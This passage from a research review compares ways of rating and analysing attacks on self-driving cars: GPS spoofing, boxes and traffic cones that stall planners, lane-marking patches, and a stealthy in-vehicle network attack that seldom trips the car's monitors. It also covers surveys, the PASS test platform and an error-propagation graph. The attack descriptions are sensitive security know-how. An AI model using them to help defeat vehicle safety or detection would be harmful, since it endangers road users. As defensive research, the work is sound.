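Knowledge scores zero in every case because Apollo's planner code is public and the GPS attacker doesn't need to know how the filter works. The feasibility of the attack with boxes rises from "low" to "high" once the result is public. The GPS attack stays difficult even for someone repeating it, because it requires a moving vehicle that tracks the target, a transmitter and people who can operate both.

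Small changes in judgement can alter these results. If an analyst thinks following the victim closely enough is difficult, the repeated GPS attack scores 29 and its rating becomes "very low". If one expert with specialised equipment is enough, it scores 18 and the rating becomes "medium". Breier and Hou found the same problem with hardware attacks. One of their four examples received all four ratings, depending on whether the method was already public and who the attacker was. They also cite industry criticism that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently.

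Evaluators who certify smart cards rate the effort to find an attack separately from the effort to repeat it. Breier and Hou note that ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction. The boxes show that it would help a great deal in rating attacks on driving agents.

The two simpler methods in the standard would handle some of the cases badly. One of them looks only at how the attacker reaches the target and rates anything that requires physical access as "very low". The other calculates a score from four weights:

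$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U$$

V stands for the attacker's route to the target, C for complexity, P for the privileges required and U for whether a user must act. Scores up to 1.05 count as "very low". For physical access V is 0.20, so even with the easiest values for the other three, the score is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91. Placing a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet presumably counts as physical access. Both methods would then rate it "very low", although activists in San Francisco placed cones this way dozens of times.

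An attack that needs less inside knowledge can have a feasibility rating two levels higher. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (Ud din and Ahmed, 2026) compares two ways to make a simulated car leave its lane by falsifying data on its internal network. These are not sensor attacks, but the rating works in the same way. One attacker knew the design of the car's position estimator, and the other learned its normal behaviour from recorded traffic. The second attacker needed 13 fewer points, which raised the feasibility from "low" to "high". On the example scale, the step from confidential to public knowledge is worth 7 points, so other factors must account for the rest.

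Ud din and Ahmed also found that the standard calculation ignores detection. Their attack received the same maximum risk value as four cruder ones, even though the car's monitors raised alarms no more than 2.4% of the time during it, compared with 66% to 100% during conventional attacks. They propose a risk value that takes the measured alarm rate into account. For sensor attacks, a detector such as LD³ would then lower the risk value. Detection should not lower it for forced stops, though, because the alarm can stop the car.

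Researchers have begun to apply the standard to sensor attacks. In *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Kühr, Hamad and colleagues rate published camera attacks from 1 to 4 for impact and for feasibility, then combine the two ratings into an overall risk from 1 to 5. Their online tool lets others check the ratings and add new attacks.

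### Shen and colleagues' taxonomy and the missing system-level tests

A feasibility rating assumes that the attack has its intended effect on the car. Shen, Wang and colleagues give two reasons why it may not, which they call "semantic gaps". First, an attacker can stick a patterned sheet on the road but cannot set each pixel in the camera image, so a pattern that works in software may fail in the street. Second, a wrong output from one model may not change how the car drives. Their survey includes only studies that try to bridge these gaps.

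Their taxonomy sorts each attack by the component it targets, the attacker's goal, the means of attack, the attacker's knowledge and the level at which the researchers measured success. Integrity violations, which include both forced stops and lane departures, make up 96.3% of the attacks. The rest target confidential information. None target availability, which here means a component's ability to deliver usable output on time.

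Attacks on the physical surroundings can change the texture, shape or position of objects. The printed patches and the road patches change texture, and Wan and colleagues' boxes change only position. The false GPS and LiDAR signals act on a sensor. Ghost objects in a digital image would need access to the car's software. Many of the attacks on vision-language and generative models might not qualify for the survey, which excludes changes to digital images unless the researchers justify how an attacker could make them.

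More than 86% of the surveyed works target perception, and none target prediction or planning. Wan and colleagues' study, published the same year as the survey, shows that planners are also vulnerable. Their attacks work even though the car detects every object correctly, so better perception would not prevent them.

The survey's most important finding is the shortage of system-level tests. Only 16 of its 63 entries (25.4%), drawn from 53 papers, include such a test, whereas 90.5% measure success at the component level. In earlier surveys of related fields, all the attacks on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition had system-level tests. Cost is one likely reason for the shortage, since a self-driving research car costs about $250,000 and needs a safe place to drive.

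The survey cites an estimate by Jia and colleagues that even an attack that deceives object detection 98% of the time may not affect object tracking, because the tracker bridges short gaps. Although this is an extreme figure for one kind of attack, it means that a high success rate against a component does not establish a threat to the car.

Shen, Wang and colleagues responded by building PASS, a platform with common driving scenarios and measures, and a modular driving system into which researchers can plug an attack or a defence. PASS relies mainly on simulation, and they report that the results of representative attacks in an industry-grade simulator correlated strongly with those in the physical world. Wong and colleagues chose CARLA for a similar purpose because platforms such as Apollo and PASS require researchers to assemble more of the system themselves.

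The survey covers research up to early 2022, so its percentages do not describe the field today. All seven cases compared here include some test beyond a single component, but they are not a representative sample, and several included little closed-loop testing. The GPS study had two simulator runs, and Wan and colleagues tested three of their nine flaws with complete driving systems.

### A graph of how errors reach the car's movement

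A system-level test shows whether an attack works on one system. Zhang, Luo and colleagues developed a way to describe why it works or fails. They selected 121 papers from the years 2015 to 2025, on cars, ground robots and drones, and drew a "system error propagation graph" for the attacks:

$$\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{T})$$

V is a set of nodes, each of which is an attack, an error inside the system or an effect in the physical world. T is a set of transitions between nodes, each with a condition that must hold for one node to lead to the next. For example, false GPS signals lead to a wrong GPS position, then to a wrong estimated position, a wrong plan and finally a car off the road. The wrong GPS position leads to a wrong estimated position only if GPS dominates the sensor fusion, as it does under the take-over effect in Apollo's filter.

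The lane-marking attacks involve fewer steps. A patch makes the car detect the wrong lane, plan the wrong path and drive off the road, and the attacker doesn't have to fool sensor fusion. This matches OpenPilot, where no other sensor checked the lane lines. A manufacturer could add a check by comparing the detected lines with a map.

Nodes also have attributes. Precision is how well the attacker controls the error, continuity is how reliably the error persists from frame to frame, and intensity is how far it exceeds ordinary faults. Other attributes record whether the victim is moving, whether the error changes over time and how close the false object is to the car.

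Rules determine how the attributes change along the path. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, such as Cao and colleagues' LiDAR patterns at about 75%, has at most "medium" continuity. Object tracking can raise continuity from "medium" to "high" because it bridges missing frames. An error must have high continuity and change over time to mislead the prediction of another vehicle's path. A collision or a hard brake requires an error close to a moving victim.

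Two experts drew each graph independently and then resolved their disagreements. Fifteen researchers in vehicle security later reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each of six criteria. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. The review supports using the graphs as summaries of the papers, but it didn't test whether the attacks would work on the road.

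Many of the findings concern obstacles to real attacks. Sensor fusion can cancel an error in one sensor, but researchers have rarely tested this. Attackers also lose precision outside the laboratory. Zhang, Luo and colleagues write that GPS spoofing is often precise only to about a metre, which makes the fine control assumed in the FusionRipper study look optimistic. In earlier work on deceiving path prediction, researchers also found that sustaining an error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

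Researchers also often test on oversimplified systems. Apollo, for example, uses its neural network for path prediction only if an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise its predictions mainly follow the lanes. Apollo also may not predict that a parked car will move, so a published attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could fail on Apollo. Misread signs, detection delays and wrong predictions cause harm only in particular traffic situations, which the attacker has to create or wait for.

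Two findings favour the attacker. Tracking and prediction can turn a distant false object into an apparent collision nearby, and a wrong position estimate can spread to object detection, prediction and planning, which all depend on it. From these findings, the study proposes 12 new types of attack and tests three of them on recorded driving data. The tests connect a separate detector, tracker and predictor, but include no planner or moving car. The study itself warns about simplified systems like this, and the researchers say that further real-world tests are needed to judge full feasibility.

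The graph fits some of the seven cases better than others. Its nodes are errors, but in Wan and colleagues' study the car detects the boxes correctly, so the entry for that attack goes straight from a physical object to a planning error. The entry then ends at "braking", which leaves out the permanent stop that makes the attack serious.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues also exclude end-to-end agents and systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind vision-language driving. Their findings therefore do not directly cover the printed patches and camera interference in CARLA or most of the attacks on newer models. One could still draw a partial graph for an agent such as TCP. It would lead from a patch to wrong waypoints and, if the GPS rules do not override them, to wrong steering. The graph could not include separate detection or tracking errors, since there are none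 inside the network between the image and the waypoints.
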